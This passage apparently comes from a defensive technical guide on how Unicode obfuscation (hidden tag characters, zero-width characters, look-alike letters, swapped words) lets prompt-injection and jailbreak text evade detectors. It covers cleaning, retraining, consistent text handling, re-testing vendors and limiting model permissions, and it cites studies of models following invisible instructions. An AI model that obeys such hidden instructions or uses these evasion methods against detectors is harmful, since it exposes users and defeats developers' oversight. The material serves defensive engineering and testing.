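The report is strong evidence that attackers use such alterations outside laboratories, but it gives no evasion rate. Microsoft says its email protection flagged more than 99% of the messages through layers that did not depend on recognising the tag characters, such as checks on the sender, links and domain. A prompt-injection detector often has only the text, so it cannot check a sender's reputation. Microsoft sells this email protection and does not say how well its text classifiers would have done alone.

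ActiveCampaign, the marketing service that carried most of the messages, told Microsoft that its moderation system classifies messages the same way with or without the invisible characters. That is the right comparison, but the company published no figures.

Microsoft's advice to treat tag characters as a warning sign works only while attackers keep using them. The wider phishing campaign began before its senders started using tag characters and continued after they stopped.

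### Mapping look-alike letters

Unicode's table of easily confused characters has about 6,500 entries. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) describes how to use the table to check whether two strings look alike. A program splits accented letters into base letters and accents, deletes default-ignorable characters, replaces each remaining character with a standard look-alike, and then splits accented letters again. If two strings produce the same output, a reader could confuse them.

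That output is meant for comparison, and the Unicode Consortium warns against displaying it. The table turns the digit 1 into a lower-case l, so "p1ano" becomes "plano". It also turns an ordinary m into "rn", because the two look similar in many fonts. This is harmless when a program compares two usernames, since both are changed in the same way. But a detector would receive "rnusic" instead of "music", a word that probably never appeared in its training data.

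Shill and Nandi compared this full table with a short, hand-picked one of 47 pairs. The full table removed 98.0% of the substituted characters and the short one only 61.8%. But the short table restored detection to between 86% and 104% of its original level, while the full table failed to restore it and raised false positives on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors. This is probably because the full table also changes ordinary English letters. Developers should therefore choose a table by its effect on the detector's verdicts, and test it on harmless text too.

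The short table restored only 31% of the documents exactly. Evidently, the detectors could work with imperfectly repaired text as long as it contained enough familiar words.

The order of the steps also matters. A post on paultendo's personal blog, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counts the characters that the look-alike table and NFKC convert differently. For example, the old-fashioned long s (ſ) looks like an f, so the look-alike table converts it to f, while NFKC converts it to s. Running NFKC first gives the correct letter.

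When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms, cleaning restored none of the documents.

### Training on altered text

Retraining is the only one of these repairs that can also help against changed words, because it changes what the detector recognises. Mady and colleagues tested how retraining combines with cleaning. They trained versions of their AI-text detector on raw examples, which included altered text, or on cleaned ones, then scored raw or cleaned test documents. The table gives the share of AI-written documents each combination caught at a 1% false positive rate.

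| Training examples | Test text left as received | Test text cleaned before scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | 79.48% | 94.52% |
| Raw, including altered text | 93.78% | 96.57% |

Cleaning the training examples was a mistake because it removed altered examples the detector could have learned from. In one collection, cleaning turned 35.4% of the examples into exact copies of others, which the software then discarded. Training on the altered text and cleaning only the text the detector receives in use worked best.

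Training on altered text produced most of the improvement even without cleaning, but the test used the same kinds of alteration as the training data, so it is less clear how well such a detector handles new kinds. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training models to resist one type of attack often helped little against others, and sometimes made the models more vulnerable. Like detectors, these models turn text into a score, but they use it to rank search results or rate answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about detectors.

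Harmless training examples need the same alterations as attacks. Otherwise the detector may learn that odd spelling means an attack, as Granite Guardian apparently did with digits. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model trained on 38,729 altered examples, both harmful and harmless, covering eight kinds of alteration. Its developers kept the test prompts out of training but included all eight kinds of alteration, so a high score would not show that the model can handle other kinds.

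Detectors with high scores can also have weak spots. For *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, Mashaido and Das (2026) trained several small BERT-type detectors that classified altered prompts almost perfectly. But some altered prompts had nearly the same embeddings as clean ones, so the detectors may have had little margin for further changes. This finding rests partly on the smallest distance between embeddings in the data, which describes the closest prompts rather than typical ones.

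### The same cleaned text for both programs

The detector's verdict is useful only if it applies to the text the protected model receives, so an application should clean the text once and give that same copy to both the detector and the model. The table shows what can go wrong otherwise.

| Copy that the application cleans | Zero-width characters inside "piano" | A message hidden in tag characters |
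|---|---|---|
| Neither | The detector scores fragments, and the model may still read the word | The detector may miss the message, and the model may follow it |
| Detector's only | The detector scores "piano", and the model may read the altered word | The detector scores only the visible text, and the model may follow the message |
| Model's only | The detector scores fragments, and the model receives "piano" | The model never receives the message |
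| Both | Both receive "piano" | Neither receives the message |

Cleaning only the detector's copy of the text is the most misleading arrangement. Even a perfect detector would miss a hidden message if cleaning removed it from that copy, and the model would still receive the message in the original text.

Cleaning only the model's copy stops the hidden message but helps an attack in visible words, which then reaches the model in perfect spelling.

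The cleaned copy also has to be the final one. If an application cleans a web page and later converts the page's character codes into characters, it can bring back zero-width spaces. The Unicode Consortium notes that joining two normalised strings can produce one that is not normalised. An application should decode and join the text, then clean it, then send it to both programs. If it uses Spotlighting, it has to clean the text before encoding it.

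*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned version, recording what was removed, and raising an alarm if that included control or formatting characters. The application then keeps the warning sign even though neither the detector nor the model receives the characters. The paper also recommends testing whether the detector's and model's tokenizers treat unusual characters alike.

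### What cleaning damages

If the model receives the cleaned text, any damage from cleaning also affects its answers. The Unicode Consortium gives examples of words that need invisible characters. In Persian, words for "a letter" and "names" differ only by a zero-width non-joiner, which keeps two letters from connecting. A Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without the same character. In Sinhala, deleting a related character, the zero-width joiner, gives the name "Sri Lanka" an unacceptable form. If cleaning removed these characters, an assistant asked to translate or correct the text would start from a spelling that the user never typed.

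Joiners also link several emojis into one picture, such as a family, and deleting them leaves separate people. Removing tag characters turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags. AWS considers that a minor loss for most businesses.

A narrower filter can avoid most of this damage. The Unicode Consortium lists where joiners belong, such as between Persian letters that would otherwise connect. It wrote these rules for usernames and similar identifiers, but a text filter could adapt them to keep joiners in Persian words and delete them from "piano". Emojis would need their own exceptions. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a study of how models respond to invisible instructions, advises targeting the patterns that carry hidden text rather than whole categories of characters.

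Look-alike mapping is riskier for text in other alphabets. For example, the Russian word "сор" (litter) would become "cop". Mapping letters only in words that mix alphabets, such as "piаno" with a Cyrillic "а", would limit the damage by leaving "сор" unchanged. However, it would miss words spelled entirely in look-alikes, such as "scope" in Cyrillic letters. Adding a check for such words isn't simple, because the Unicode Consortium expects its method to flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings.

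NFKC can change meaning even in English text, for example by turning 2⁵, which is 32, into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

An application that handles mathematics or many languages can make a limited exception to the same-text rule. It can run the detector on both the original and the mapped copy, block the text if either looks like an attack, and otherwise give the model the original. This is safe only for steps that replace characters, because the mapped copy still contains every word, whereas deletions can remove a whole message from it. Scoring two copies also takes twice the computation and will probably raise more false alarms.

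### Re-testing a vendor's update

To learn whether an update closed a gap, testers should run the same prompts through the old and new versions of the detector, in both ordinary and altered spelling. The results for ordinary spelling show which attacks the detector misses anyway. Testers can keep the old file of a detector they can download, but they cannot go back to the old version of a hosted service, so they have to save its verdicts before the update, along with the date, interface version and settings.

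The results should record which prompts received a different verdict. Suppose the new version catches five altered prompts that the old one missed, and misses none that the old one caught. If improvements and setbacks were equally likely, all five changes would go the same way by chance one time in 16, and six changes would do so one time in 32. A smaller difference is weak evidence, however large the test set.

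Vendors can train on published prompts and may keep prompts customers send to a hosted service. Testers therefore also need prompts they have never published or submitted. More importantly, they need at least one kind of alteration the vendor is unlikely to have used in training. If detection improves only for the kinds named in an earlier report, the update fixed those cases and not the wider weakness.

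Testers should set each version's threshold so that it flags the same share of ordinary harmless text, then keep it fixed. They should also alter harmless text in the same ways as the attacks, because the results can be misleading otherwise. When Shill and Nandi inserted zero-width characters only into AI-written documents, one detector's AUC rose from 0.752 to 0.996. When they altered the human documents too, the AUC fell to 0.576, barely better than guessing, because the detector was reacting to the characters. Azure's detector may also have been reacting to the characters in 2024, when they appeared to raise its detection rate to 100%.

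Across nine detectors and 11 kinds of alteration, Shill and Nandi found 22 combinations in which altering only the AI-written text seemed to improve detection. None of these gains remained once they altered both kinds of text.

Finally, testers need to know whether the protected model still follows the altered text. They can alter a harmless instruction, such as a request to end the answer with the word "piano", and send it to the model without a detector. Also asking the model to copy out the altered text would show whether it failed to read the instruction or refused to act on it.

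This check should give the model the same tools it has in the real application. *Reverse CAPTCHA* found that models almost never followed invisible instructions without tools or hints for decoding them. With hints, the highest rates of following them were between 69% and 100%. Tool access also mattered, because a model that can run programs can use one to decode the characters. Trend Micro's earlier test used different models and a different method. A developer cannot safely apply a rate from either study to another system.

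### How many prompts a test needs

A perfect result on a small test leaves room for a meaningful evasion rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that none of n independent prompts evades the detector is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 78 jailbreaks that Hackett and colleagues used, the limit is about 3.8%.

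| Prompts tested, with no evasions | Highest evasion rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 78 | 3.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 476 | 0.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 3.8% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 85% of the time.

Altering the same 78 prompts in 12 ways produces 936 texts, but not 936 independent prompts, because versions of one jailbreak share its wording and length, so the detector is likely to treat them similarly. The limit for each alteration therefore remains 3.8%, and testers need more original prompts to lower it.

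The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the test prompts, so it cannot account for an attacker who studies the detector and keeps changing the text, as in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues.

### Limits on what the model can do

Some safeguards still work when the detector misses an attack and the model follows it. The most important is to restrict the model's permissions. In AWS's example, an assistant that only summarises emails does not need to be able to delete them. If the developer gives it read-only access, a hidden instruction can still spoil the summary but cannot delete any emails. Microsoft likewise says that the possible harm from hidden text depends on the assistant's permissions and safeguards.

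Read-only access does not prevent leaks if the assistant can also send information elsewhere. An assistant that reads private mail should not be able to contact arbitrary websites or addresses in the same session. If it needs to send a reply or make a payment, for example, the application can ask the user to confirm the exact recipient and contents. Ordinary software, not the model, should write the confirmation, because an instruction that controls the model could also change how it describes the action.

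These limits apply equally to look-alike letters, hidden text and changed words, since they do not depend on how the attacker wrote the instruction. They protect much less against a jailbreak meant to obtain a harmful answer, because the model always has permission to write an answer. The remaining defences are the model's safety training and a check on its output. An output check has an advantage over an input detector because the model often answers in ordinary spelling even when the attacker altered the request.
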